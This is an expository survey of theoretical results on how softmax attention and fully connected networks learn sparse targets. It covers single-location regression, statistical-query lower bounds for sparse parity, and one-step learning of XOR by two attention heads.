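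In the task that Zhang and colleagues study, the encoding no longer helps identify the relevant tokens. The same $k$ positions are relevant in every example, and the network has to learn which they are. Gradient descent finds them from a zero initialization. In an experiment with 20 tokens, four of them relevant, the trained head attended to the right four. The search is easy because the target is an average, so each relevant position is individually correlated with it, as with AND but not with parity.

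In this analysis, longer inputs require many more training steps. The excess loss after $t$ steps is of order $kT^4/(\eta t)$, so increasing the input length from 20 to 200 tokens multiplies the required steps by 10,000 at the same step size. Part of this growth comes from the conventions of summing the errors at all $T$ output positions in the loss and dividing the head's scores by $\sqrt{T}$.

The proof also requires the input at every position to vary. When Zhang and colleagues trained a head on images of handwritten digits to imitate a layer that averages neighbouring patches, it learned the right attention pattern except near the edges, where the images are almost always blank.

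### Recognising the relevant token by its content

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduces a problem in which one token determines the answer and its position changes at random. Nothing else in the input indicates which token it is, so the learner can identify it only from its content. The relevant token has a mean of $\sqrt{d/2}$ along a hidden direction $u$, while the others have mean zero. The target is the relevant token's component along a second hidden direction $v$, plus noise. The learner has to find $u$ to recognise the token and $v$ to predict the target from it.

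A linear predictor applied to all the tokens side by side is almost useless here, because its weights for each position are fixed. Suppose the target has variance 0.5, there is no noise, and the relevant token is equally likely to be any of ten. The best linear predictor has an error of 0.474, against 0.5 for always predicting zero. This difference disappears as the number of tokens grows.

To simplify the mathematics, Marion and colleagues replace softmax with a function that acts on each score separately and levels off at $-1$ and $1$. If the hidden directions are known and $d$ grows faster than the number of tokens, the resulting predictor's error approaches the noise level, the lowest possible. The relevant token's score lies well within the flat part of the curve, so the token passes through at full strength. The other tokens have scores near zero and contribute little.

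They also proved that gradient descent on the exact expected error recovers both directions, up to a shared change of sign that doesn't affect the predictions. The proof assumes that, at the start, the estimate of $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, the estimate of $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, and the two estimates are perpendicular to each other. Guaranteeing this would require knowing $u$ and $v$ in advance, but random vectors in many dimensions nearly meet these conditions. In 30 runs with $d = 400$ and ten tokens, training from random starts succeeded when the researchers gradually reduced the factor that multiplies the scores. It didn't always succeed with a constant factor. The estimate of $v$ became accurate much sooner than the estimate of $u$, so here too the model learned the values before the attention.

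Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, put softmax back and proved that it is exactly the right function for this problem. Let $\nu$ be the squared distance, in standard deviations, between the relevant token's mean along $u$ and that of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token $j$ is the relevant one, given all the tokens, is

$$\frac{\exp(\sqrt{\nu}\; x_j^\top u)}{\sum_l \exp(\sqrt{\nu}\; x_l^\top u)} .$$

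The best possible prediction weights each token's component along $v$ by this probability. A softmax head computes this prediction when its scores are $\sqrt{\nu}\, x_j^\top u$.

Theorists often study linear attention because it is easier to analyse than softmax attention. It gives token $j$ a weight of one plus its score, so it cannot suppress the irrelevant tokens as sharply as softmax does. As the signal strength $\nu$ grows, the error of linear attention falls only like $1/\nu$, while the error of softmax falls exponentially. With ten tokens and $\nu = 100$, linear attention still has an error of 0.09, compared with an error of 1 for always answering zero.

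The gap between softmax and linear attention is wider in a second version, where the relevant token is the one with the largest component along $u$. Softmax attention can make the error arbitrarily small at any length. The lowest error linear attention can reach is 0.66 with 10 tokens, 0.93 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000. These figures assume weights that don't mix the two hidden directions. The researchers argue that training from a random start leads to such weights, but they leave a formal proof to future work.

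Normalisation also contributes to the advantage. Suppose inputs have one, two or three tokens with equal probability, and the relevant token has no distinguishing mark. The best strategy is to average the tokens present, which softmax does automatically, giving an error of 0.39. Linear attention has to use the same weight for all three lengths, which gives an error of 0.5.

The evidence is less firm when the number of examples is limited. Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, to predict the error when the number of examples is proportional to $d$. Simulations with three tokens closely matched the predictions. Softmax attention had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested, although it was no longer the best possible method.

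Both papers compare attention with linear methods, not with trained fully connected networks. They help explain why softmax is good at retrieval, but a network with nonlinear hidden layers is a stronger baseline than a linear predictor.

### Several patterns, one after another

A single head starting from zero has only one pattern to learn. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied how several heads learn several patterns. They trained a one-layer Transformer to predict the next token of a random sequence. That token depended on the previous twelve, which were divided into three groups of four, and some groups influenced it more strongly than others. One head per group would be enough to solve the task.

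After 60 steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to its own group. When a head left the shared pattern, the remaining heads made up for its missing contribution.

This division depends on the starting weights. When Yüksel and colleagues started all the heads with identical weights, the heads received identical gradients, stayed identical and learned only the first pattern. Starting at exactly zero, which makes the analysis of one head tractable, would therefore have the same effect on a layer with several heads. Small random differences in the starting weights were enough to separate the heads, though training took longer when the differences were smaller. The order of learning depended on the groups' influence. With three equally influential groups, the heads learned one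 first and then the other two together.

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler regression task, again with unlimited data. They give conditions under which nearly identical heads all converge to the strongest pattern, and then describe how one head can break away. Their experiments also varied the amount of data, which the theory does not cover. With smaller training sets, the Transformer went through fewer stages before its error on new data stopped falling. With 600 training sequences, it attended to the two most influential groups and almost ignored the third.

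## Why sparse parity is hard for gradient training, and what fully connected networks achieve

Gradient descent could find the relevant tokens in the previous section's tasks because each one was individually correlated with the target. In a sparse parity, no single bit is correlated with the target, which makes parity hard for every method that learns from noisy averages over the data, whatever the architecture. Fully connected networks can still learn it when $k$ is small, and some use close to the least computation possible for such methods.

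### Why parities are uncorrelated

With bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, the parity of a subset $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. If we multiply two parities, every bit they share appears twice and drops out, because $x_i^2 = 1$. The bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets remain. Random bits are independent and average zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\, \chi_{S'}(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{whenever } S \ne S' .$$

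If $S'$ is a single position, the equation shows that no single bit predicts the label.

Parities therefore behave like perpendicular vectors of length one, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies to them. For any function $g$ with values between $-1$ and 1,

$$\sum_{|S| = k} \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\, \chi_S(x)\big]^2 \le 1 .$$

Therefore, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation larger than $\tau$ with $g$. For $T = 1000$ and $k = 3$, there are 166,167,000 parities, and at most 100 of them can have a correlation above 0.1 with any given function.

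### The statistical-query bound

In 1998 Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, in which the learner receives averages over the data distribution and never sees individual examples. In each query, the learner picks a function $q(x, y)$ of the input and the label, with values between $-1$ and 1, and receives the average of $q$ with an error of up to $\tau$.

The label has only two values, so every query has the form

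$$q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)\, y .$$

The average of $a(x)$ does not depend on the hidden subset. The average of $b(x)\,y$ is the correlation between $b$ and the true parity. If that correlation is no larger than $\tau$, the average of $a(x)$ alone is an acceptable answer. From this answer the learner can conclude only that $S$ is not one of the few subsets whose parity correlates strongly with $b$, and there are at most $1/\tau^2$ of those. To be certain of $S$, the learner has to rule out every other subset, so the number of queries $N$ must satisfy

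$$N \ge \tau^2 \left( \binom{T}{k} - 1 \right) .$$

For a fixed tolerance $\tau$, the minimum number of queries grows like $T^k$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $T = 1000$, it is about 1.7 million for $k = 3$ and $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ for $k = 10$.

An average over $B$ random examples has an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{B}$, so $\tau^2$ is about $1/B$. The number of queries times the number of examples per query must therefore be at least about $\binom{T}{k}$, the number of subsets. A learner can make fewer queries if it averages over more examples for each one. The proof uses only the fact that parities are uncorrelated, so the bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

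### From queries to gradients

Gradient descent makes queries of exactly this kind. For a network $f$ with squared loss $\frac12 (f(x) - y)^2$, the derivative with respect to a weight $\theta$ is the average of

$$f(x)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}(x) \; - \; y\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}(x) .$$

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. It is a correlation between the label and a function of the input, so each step uses one query per weight.

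In 2023 Edelman and colleagues turned this into a bound that combines four resources. Let the network have $P$ weights, let training run for $t$ steps, and let each entry of the gradient contain an error of up to $\tau$. They proved that if

$$\frac{P\,t}{\tau^2} \le \frac{\delta}{2} \binom{T}{k} ,$$

then for at least one parity, the weights have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of following a path that doesn't depend on the parity at all. The fourth resource is $\delta$, which stands for luck. A learner that tests one random subset has a tiny chance of success, and with a hundred times the budget its chance is a hundred times larger.

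With $T = 1000$ and $k = 10$, a network with a million weights, trained on gradients that each average over a million examples, needs more than 66 billion steps for a failure rate below one half. With $k = 3$, the first step already exceeds the limit for the same network, so the bound rules out nothing.

The proof does not depend on the form of $f$, so it also covers Transformers. A small network makes fewer queries per step, so it needs more steps or more precise gradients. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves that attention can learn XOR with a number of parameters that grows only like a power of $\log T$, while a fully connected network needs at least on the order of $T$. Given this tradeoff, the saving in parameters does not by itself imply a saving in examples.

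Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, identify two weaknesses in the query bound. The proof lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas the errors in real training are random. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which leaves open whether a particular parity is hard. They also cite work by Emmanuel Abbe, Colin Sandon and others on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few random examples. In that work, SGD on contrived networks can simulate an arbitrary program, so it can learn any parity by carrying out Gaussian elimination.

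### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

The query bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because it works with individual examples. It treats each example as a linear equation, which a learner given only averages cannot do, and adds equations together until each contains a single unknown. For $T = 1000$, this takes on the order of a billion bit operations, whether $k$ is 3 or 500.

The same procedure breaks down when some labels are wrong. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $s$ labels is right with probability

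$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\eta)^s}{2} .$$

With 1,000 unknowns, a final equation typically combines about 500 examples. If only 1 percent of the labels are wrong ($\eta = 0.01$), the combined label is right with probability 50.002 percent, so it is useless. Noise has much less effect on averages. It multiplies every correlation by $1 - 2\eta$, which is 0.98 here, and about 4 percent more examples compensate for that. Consistent with this, Barak and colleagues found that their networks still learned parities when a constant fraction of the labels was wrong.

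Faster algorithms for noisy parities limit how many labels they combine, or avoid adding equations. In 2003 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman gave an algorithm that uses enough examples to find pairs agreeing on a whole block of bits. Adding such a pair cancels the block, so each final equation combines only about $\sqrt{T}$ labels. The algorithm takes $2^{O(T/\log T)}$ time for a parity of any size, which is slower than testing every subset of $k$ bits when $k$ is small. But it learns parities on the first $\log T \log\log T$ bits in polynomial time despite noise, which no statistical-query algorithm can do.

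For sparse parities, Gregory Valiant reduced the running time to about $T^{0.8k}$ in 2012. If $S$ consists of two halves $A$ and $B$, $y\,\chi_A(x)$ correlates with $\chi_B(x)$. There are about $T^{k/2}$ candidates for each half, and the task is to find the correlated pair among them. Fast matrix multiplication does this without checking every pair. Elena Grigorescu, Lev Reyzin and Santosh Vempala gave an algorithm in 2011 whose exponent is close to $k/2$ when few labels are wrong.

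All of these exponents for sparse parity are proportional to $k$. Michael Alekhnovich conjectured in 2003 that noisy parities are hard for every efficient algorithm, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this conjecture. A new algorithm could refute it but would not change the statistical-query bound.

### Where the gradient signal comes from

Networks learn sparse parities even though no bit correlates with the label. The explanation of Barak and colleagues starts with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1. Suppose training minimises the correlation loss $-y f(x)$. The neuron is active when the sum of the bits is positive, and gradient descent then pushes weight $i$ by an amount proportional to

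$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, y\, x_i \; \mathbf{1}\big\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0\big\} \Big] ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the label is the XOR of the first two bits, $y = x_1 x_2$. For the first weight, $y x_1 = x_2$. The neuron is slightly more likely to be active when $x_2 = 1$, so the average is positive. For the seventeenth weight, $y x_{17}$ is a product of three bits, which is much less correlated with the sign of the sum. With $T = 101$, the exact averages are 0.0398 for the two relevant weights and −0.0004 for the other 99. An average over 20,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.005, so the relevant weights can be distinguished from the others after one step.

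In general, the gradient at a relevant position is the correlation between the neuron's activity and a parity of $k - 1$ bits, while at an irrelevant position the parity has $k + 1$ bits. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two a Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with all the parities are its Fourier coefficients. For this neuron the gap shrinks like $T^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes on the order of $T^{k-1}$ examples. With $T = 101$ and $k = 4$, the averages at the relevant positions are 0.0004, and reaching the same confidence takes about 200 million examples.

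A single neuron can reveal the subset but cannot compute the parity. For even $k$, Barak and colleagues proved that a ReLU network of roughly $2^k k$ neurons, starting from random weights of $+1$ and $-1$, learns the whole function. It needs batches of about $T^k$ examples and about $T^{k+1}$ examples in total. The result is restricted to even $k$ because, when $T$ is odd, the majority function is uncorrelated with parities of an even number of bits. For odd $k$, this would make the relevant gradients of the simple neuron above exactly zero.

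The gap helps only if training changes the first-layer weights. In very wide networks with suitable scaling, these weights stay so close to their starting values that training amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features, known as the neural tangent kernel setting. Because parities are mutually uncorrelated, one fixed set of features cannot suit them all. Edelman and colleagues note that no fixed kernel achieves a low squared error on $k$-bit parities with fewer than about $T^k$ examples, however wide the network is.

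### Progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues tested 15 network configurations on parities with $T$ up to 30 and $k$ up to 4. The configurations included ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons, networks with polynomial activations, and single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped activations. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of starting weights and the batch size, from a single example to 1,024. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one learning rate. Transformers and ReLU networks with only $k$ neurons were less robust and needed batches of at least 16.

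In most configurations, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Several results contradict the idea that training searches at random until it finds the answer. A random search is as likely to succeed in its first step as in any later one, yet none of a million runs finished early. Runs with the same starting weights but different data took similar amounts of time, so the starting weights mattered more than the random order of the examples. The largest change in any weight since the start grew steadily during the plateau, although the loss did not reflect this.

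A simplified network shows how steady growth can produce a sudden jump. Barak and colleagues split the input into $k$ blocks with one relevant bit in each, and multiplied together $k$ linear functions, one per block. If all weights start at 1 and training follows the exact gradient of the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights never move. The relevant weights all share one value $w$, which grows at the rate

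$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1} ,$$

because each relevant weight's gradient is the product of the others. For $k = 3$ the solution is $w = 1/(1 - t)$.

Now let each block have 10,000 bits. The irrelevant bits in a block add up to a random number with a standard deviation of about 100, and $w$ has to compete with it. The accuracy then develops like this:

| Time $t$ | Relevant weight $w$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
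| 0 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.03% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | Nearly 100% |

After 90 percent of the training time, the relevant weights are ten times their original size, but accuracy has barely changed because the product of the three linear functions is informative only when all three functions are informative.

Barak and colleagues saw the error fall steadily from the start, without a plateau, in wide networks with polynomial activations. The favourable scaling also has limits, since the number of steps grew like a power of $T$ on small problems but the exponent increased on larger ones.

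Training on a small, fixed set of examples leads to a different delay, called grokking, in which the network memorises the examples long before its accuracy on new inputs rises. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) attributes such delays to gradients that are much larger in some directions than in others. The paper's optimiser keeps the principal directions of each layer's gradient matrix but gives them all the same size. On sparse parity, it raised test accuracy much earlier than ordinary gradient descent did.

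Their explanation is clearest in a linear model with two features, one of which has a tiny variance $\varepsilon$. Ordinary gradient descent can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps to correct the weight on that feature, while the number of steps for the equalised version does not depend on $\varepsilon$. This calculation does not cover parity, and an optimiser of this type is still subject to the query bound, which holds however the learner processes the noisy gradients.

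### What different training methods cost

The theory comes closest to ordinary training for XOR. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved that standard SGD on a ReLU network can learn the XOR of two hidden bits from about $T$ examples, up to powers of $\log T$. Both layers train at the same time, as they do in practice. Tangent-kernel methods need on the order of $T^2$ examples for the same task.

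Training begins with a small network whose outputs are close to zero. The derivative of the loss then depends almost entirely on the label, so the neurons hardly affect each other. In many neurons, the part of the weight vector that matters for XOR grows exponentially. It starts as a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the vector, so it takes time proportional to $\log T$ to become as large as the rest. In a later phase, the neurons that have learned the signal also acquire larger output weights, which make their first-layer weights grow faster. Only a small fraction of the neurons therefore need to learn the signal.

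SGD from a random start is a rotation-invariant learner, and needing about $T$ examples is close to the best such a learner can do. That is still far more than the roughly $2 \log_2 T$ labels that identify two bits in principle. The theorem's accuracy guarantee is also weak at practical lengths, because guaranteeing an error of $\epsilon$ requires $T$ to be exponentially large in a power of $1/\epsilon$, according to a comparison in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024).

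Kou and colleagues themselves treat parities of any size $k$ up to about $\sqrt{T}$. Their network applies the activation $z^k$, which suits parities well. For $k = 2$,

$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2 = 4 x_1 x_2 ,$$

so two neurons are enough to compute XOR. Larger parities need a similar sum over sign patterns, and the width grows exponentially with $k$ but not with $T$.

The training method is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for the direction. Gradients below a threshold count as zero. All weights start at $+1$ or $-1$, and weight decay shrinks them a little at each step. Irrelevant weights have an expected gradient of zero, so they decay toward zero. A neuron's relevant weights keep their values if its fixed output weight has the same sign as their product, because the gradient then exactly offsets the decay. Otherwise, the gradient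 speeds up the decay. After a number of steps proportional to $k \log T$, almost nothing is left except the neurons whose signs match, each of which depends only on the $k$ relevant bits.

The batches must be large enough to get these signs right, which takes about $T^{k-1}$ examples. The network has on the order of $T$ weights for fixed $k$, so the number of weights times the number of examples is about $T^k$. This is the minimum under the query bound, so by this measure sign descent is as efficient as a noisy gradient method can be. But using the activation $z^k$ requires knowing $k$ in advance. The method also depends on the data's coordinate axes because it takes the sign for each weight separately, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse if the data come in unknown coordinates. Adam behaves much like sign descent when its steps are small, so the analysis is somewhat relevant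 to practice.

For fixed $k$ and a fixed target accuracy, and leaving out logarithmic factors in the number of examples, the proven upper bounds compare as follows:

| Method | Relevant bits | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SGD, ReLU | 2 | Power of $\log T$ | $T$ | Power of $\log T$ |
| SGD from weights of $\pm 1$, ReLU | Even $k$ | Constant | $T^{k+1}$ | $T$ |
| Sign descent, activation $z^k$ | Any $k$ | Constant | $T^{k-1}$ | $\log T$ |
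| Sparse start with $s$ inputs per neuron, ReLU | Even $k$ | $(T/s)^k$ | $s^{k-1} T^2$ | Constant |
| Mean-field Langevin dynamics | Any $k$ | $e^T$ | $T$ | $e^T$ |

The last method, a noisy form of gradient descent that Taiji Suzuki and colleagues analysed in 2023, needs only about $T$ examples for any $k$. But it requires a network width and a number of steps that are exponential in $T$, so it is useful only as evidence that the number of examples alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

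### Exchanging width for examples

The sparse start in the table is the sparse initialisation of Edelman and colleagues, which lets the designer use a wider network to reduce the number of examples needed. A neuron's $s$ random inputs include all $k$ relevant ones with probability about $(s/T)^k$, and a neuron that has all of them has a larger Fourier gap. Halving $s$ multiplies the required width by $2^k$ and divides the number of examples by $2^{k-1}$. With $k = 4$, that means 16 times as many neurons and an eighth of the examples.

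If $s$ is smaller than $k$, a neuron at best starts with $s$ of the relevant bits and has to find only the other $k - s$. For this case, Edelman and colleagues proved that one gradient step produces a small group of neurons that approximately computes the parity. They did not prove that further training isolates this group.

They also trained about 200,000 networks, with 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. Capacity-based bounds suggest the opposite, since a larger network has more ways to overfit. Many networks learned the parity from far fewer than $T^k$ examples. The benefits of width also appeared with ordinary dense starting weights, although sparse ones did better, and in smaller tests two nonzero weights per neuron worked best. At some widths, a larger training set lowered the success rate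 or slowed training.

Width helps less when fresh examples are unlimited. On a parity with $T = 40$ and $k = 3$, Barak and colleagues found that widening the network soon stopped reducing the number of training steps. With unlimited examples, nearly every neuron already receives the signal that training amplifies, so more neurons add little. When data are scarce, most neurons can't detect the signal, but a wider network is more likely to contain a few that can.

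Counting neurons can be misleading, since a thousand identical neurons make the same queries as one. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, therefore measure effective width, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all the neurons to a given accuracy. They consider learners that leave the first layer unchanged when every gradient reading is zero. For nonnegative starting weights, fixed $k$ and $n$ fresh examples, they find that the hidden parity becomes detectable when

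$$n \times \text{effective width} \approx T^{k-1} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. With $T = 1000$ and $k = 3$, the product is about a million. A network with a handful of distinct features would need about a million examples, while one with a thousand distinct features would need about a thousand.

Their upper bound uses neurons that are each connected to a pool of $s$ inputs. A pool can be used to identify one relevant bit if it contains the other $k - 1$ relevant bits, so about $(T/s)^{k-1} \log T$ pools are enough. Each pool needs about $s^{k-1}$ examples, so the number of pools times the number of examples per pool is about $T^{k-1} \log T$, regardless of $s$. The construction identifies the subset by comparing gradients with a threshold, which ordinary gradient descent does not do.

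The result also points to a difficulty in real training. Once the effective width exceeds the number of examples, the output layer may fit all the training labels using the initial features, before the first layer has found the relevant bits. In the example above, the threshold is a thousand features. Preventing memorisation may then require further control over the size of the output weights. Once a network has found the subset, a width proportional to $k$ is enough to represent the parity, so most of the width is needed only to find the subset.

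### Why long parities defeat random starting weights

The successful methods above rely on $k$ being small. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for large $k$, a standard network fails on every individual parity, including the parity of all $T$ bits. This goes beyond the query bound, which doesn't rule out that a particular parity is easy. A result about one fixed target has to restrict the algorithm, because a program that always outputs that target would succeed. They therefore analyzed a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and the correlation loss. Training follows the exact gradient plus random Gaussian noise, rather than noise chosen by an adversary.

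The proof examines how a neuron's activity correlates with a parity when its weights are random. For a neuron with equal weights, the correlation with the parity of all bits can be as large as about $1/\sqrt{T}$. With Gaussian weights $w$, Shoshani and Shamir showed that

$$\mathbb{E}_w \Big[ \mathbb{E}_x\big[ \chi_S(x)\, \mathbf{1}\{w^\top x > 0\} \big]^2 \Big] < 6\, e^{-k/4} .$$

At $k = 100$, the typical correlation is at most about 0.00001. The key step is to average over $w$ first. The probability that two inputs $x$ and $x'$ both activate a random neuron depends only on the angle between them and has a power series in $x^\top x'$. Every term of degree below $k$ becomes zero when multiplied by the parity and averaged, because it involves too few bits, and the remaining terms are exponentially small.

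With such small gradients, the injected noise dominates and the weights follow a random walk. The loss therefore stays within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero, which is the loss of a network that always outputs zero, unless the number of steps or another training parameter is exponential in $k$. Since $k + 1$ ReLU neurons can represent the parity exactly, the failure comes from training rather than limited capacity.

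The constants limit the theorem to very long parities. For $T = 2000$, a thousand neurons, a thousand steps and noise with a standard deviation of 1, it applies only to parities with at least 1,658 relevant bits, not to the three- or four-bit parities that networks learn in experiments. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar failure only for a single neuron. Their conjecture that parities are also hard for ordinary SGD across a very broad class of architectures remains open.

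## How attention learns sparse parity

Transformers can also learn sparse parities by gradient descent. In 2021, Edelman and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on parities of three hidden bits, with inputs of 10, 15 and 20 bits. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing for a while and then fell abruptly, a pattern also seen in fully connected networks. The Transformer eventually classified every input correctly.

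Edelman and colleagues trained the Transformer for 10,000 steps on fresh batches of 2,048 examples, and could not get it to learn any parity on inputs longer than 50 bits. A shortage of data doesn't explain this limit. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three positions from 50, and a full run used about 20 million examples, or roughly a thousand per subset. Edelman and colleagues left open why gradient descent succeeds at all on a problem that seems to require something like an exhaustive search.

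### Two heads whose outputs multiply

Han and Ghoshdastidar answered this question for the smallest case, the XOR of two hidden bits. Their model has two softmax heads, and its output is the product of the two averages. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, number the positions so that the hidden bits are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the attention weights of the two heads. The label and the output are then

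$$y = x_1 x_2, \qquad f(x) = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i x_i \Big) \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{T} b_i x_i \Big) .$$

(The paper puts a minus sign in front of both, which doesn't affect the loss.) If the first head attends only to bit 1 and the second only to bit 2, the output equals the label on every input.

Each position has a fixed encoding $v_i$, a random unit vector with $p$ entries. The heads have query vectors $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$, and softmax turns the scores $v_i^\top \theta$ into the weights $a_i$ and the scores $v_i^\top \tilde\theta$ into the weights $b_i$.

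Training changes only the two queries, which together contain $2p$ numbers. The first query starts as a random vector of length one and the second as its negative, $\tilde\theta = -\theta$.

The theorem requires encodings with at least $(\log T)^4$ entries and a step size of at least $p^{3/2} T^2$. A single step along the population gradient then brings the squared error on every input below a constant times $T^{-C}$, where $C$ is a positive constant. The probability of this approaches one as $p$ grows. The number of trained parameters can therefore grow as slowly as a power of $\log T$.

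### The loss in terms of the attention weights

Because the bits are independent, the expected loss depends only on the attention weights:

$$L = 1 - 2(a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1) + \sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2 + 2 \Big( \sum_i a_i b_i \Big)^2 - 2 \sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2 .$$

Only the term $2(a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1)$ depends on which bits are relevant. The other terms are the average squared output, which penalises attention that is concentrated in the wrong places. A few cases show what the formula rewards:

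| Attention of the two heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Both uniform over all positions | $1 - 1/T^2 - 2/T^3$ |
| Both entirely on bit 1 | 2 |
| Both split evenly between bits 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| One on bit 1, the other on bit 2 | 0 |

Training starts close to the first row, where the loss with $T = 100$ is 0.9999, almost exactly the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

Neither hidden bit is correlated with the label, but the gradient isn't zero because each head's gradient depends on the other head's average. The second head's average contains the term $b_2 x_2$, and $y x_2 = x_1$. The product of the label and this average is therefore correlated with $x_1$, with strength $b_2$, and this correlation contributes to the first head's gradient. With uniform attention, $b_2$ is $1/T$. Softmax contributes another factor of $1/T$, because when a position holds $1/T$ of the attention, a small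 increase in its score raises its weight by only about $1/T$ times that increase. The useful gradient is therefore of order $1/T^2$.

For exactly orthogonal encodings and uniform attention, the changes in the scores after one step of size $\eta$ are

$$\eta \left( \frac{2}{T^2} - \frac{4}{T^3} \right) \text{ for a relevant position}, \qquad -\frac{4\eta}{T^3} \text{ for any other} .$$

One step of size $\eta$ widens the gap between the attention scores of the relevant and irrelevant positions by exactly $2\eta/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of positions. At $T = 100$ and a step size of 1, that is 0.0002. The gap has to be about 8.5 for the two relevant positions to receive 99 percent of a head's attention, and reaching that in one step takes a step size of about 42,000.

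A step this large would ruin training in most networks. It works here because the gradient already points in the right direction and softmax weights cannot exceed one, so overshooting does no harm. The theorem sets a minimum step size but no maximum.

Shorter encodings blur the direction a little. If the encoding of an irrelevant position overlaps with $v_1$ or $v_2$, its score rises too, by an amount of order

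$$\frac{\eta}{T^2} \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{p}} .$$

With $p = (\log T)^4$, this is about $(\log T)^{3/2}$ times smaller than the gain of the relevant positions. The exponential in softmax then amplifies the difference, so the relevant positions receive nearly all of the attention.

### How the heads come to pick different bits

Besides giving both hidden bits large scores, the heads have to divide the bits between them. If both heads started with the same query, they would stay identical, as in the experiments of Yüksel and colleagues. The output would then be a square, which is never negative. On the half of inputs with label $-1$, the squared error would be at least 1, so the loss could never fall below 0.5.

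Starting with opposite queries avoids this. Leaving out smaller terms, one step changes the scores of the hidden bits as follows:

| | Score of bit 1 rises by | Score of bit 2 rises by |
|---|---|---|
| First head | $2\eta\, a_1 b_2$ | $2\eta\, a_2 b_1$ |
| Second head | $2\eta\, a_2 b_1$ | $2\eta\, a_1 b_2$ |

The product $a_1 b_2$ pushes the first head towards bit 1 and the second towards bit 2, while $a_2 b_1$ pushes them the other way round. Suppose the random query $\theta$ is slightly closer to $v_1$ than to $v_2$. Then $-\theta$ is slightly closer to $v_2$, so $a_1$ is slightly larger than $a_2$ and $b_2$ is slightly larger than $b_1$. This makes $a_1 b_2$ the larger product, so the first head moves towards bit 1 and the second towards bit 2.

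In a small example with $T = 100$ and orthogonal encodings, a larger step concentrates each head's attention more fully on one bit. The first head starts with scores of 0.05 for bit 1, −0.05 for bit 2 and zero elsewhere, and the second head starts with the opposite scores. A step of size 50,000 raises the first head's scores for the two bits to about 11 and 9. The first head then puts 89 percent of its attention on bit 1 and 11 percent on bit 2, the second head does the reverse, and the loss drops from almost 1 to about 0.08. With a step of 200,000, the first head puts 99.97 percent of its attention on bit 1, and the second puts the same share on bit 2.

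This second task is why the theorem requires a step size of $p^{3/2} T^2$, when a multiple of $T^2 \log T$ would be enough to suppress the irrelevant positions. The initial difference between the two scores is typically about $1/\sqrt{p}$, but the proof allows it to be as small as $1/p$, and a smaller difference needs a larger step to amplify it. The guarantee does not cover initial differences below $1/p$, which occur with a probability of order $1/\sqrt{p}$.

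*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) also proves that a softmax head can learn an AND or OR of many bits in one gradient step. But its training signal contains hints that directly reveal the relevant bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar use only the final labels, so the gradient has to identify the relevant bits from those labels.

### What the parameter count leaves out

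The model uses $T$ fixed position vectors, which have $Tp$ entries in total, in addition to its $2p$ trained numbers. With $T = 600$ and $p = 60$, it trains 120 numbers and looks up 36,000. Leaving the position vectors out of the parameter count is defensible, because a program could regenerate them from a random seed instead of storing them, but the model still depends on them. If training also adjusted them, the saving in trained parameters would disappear.

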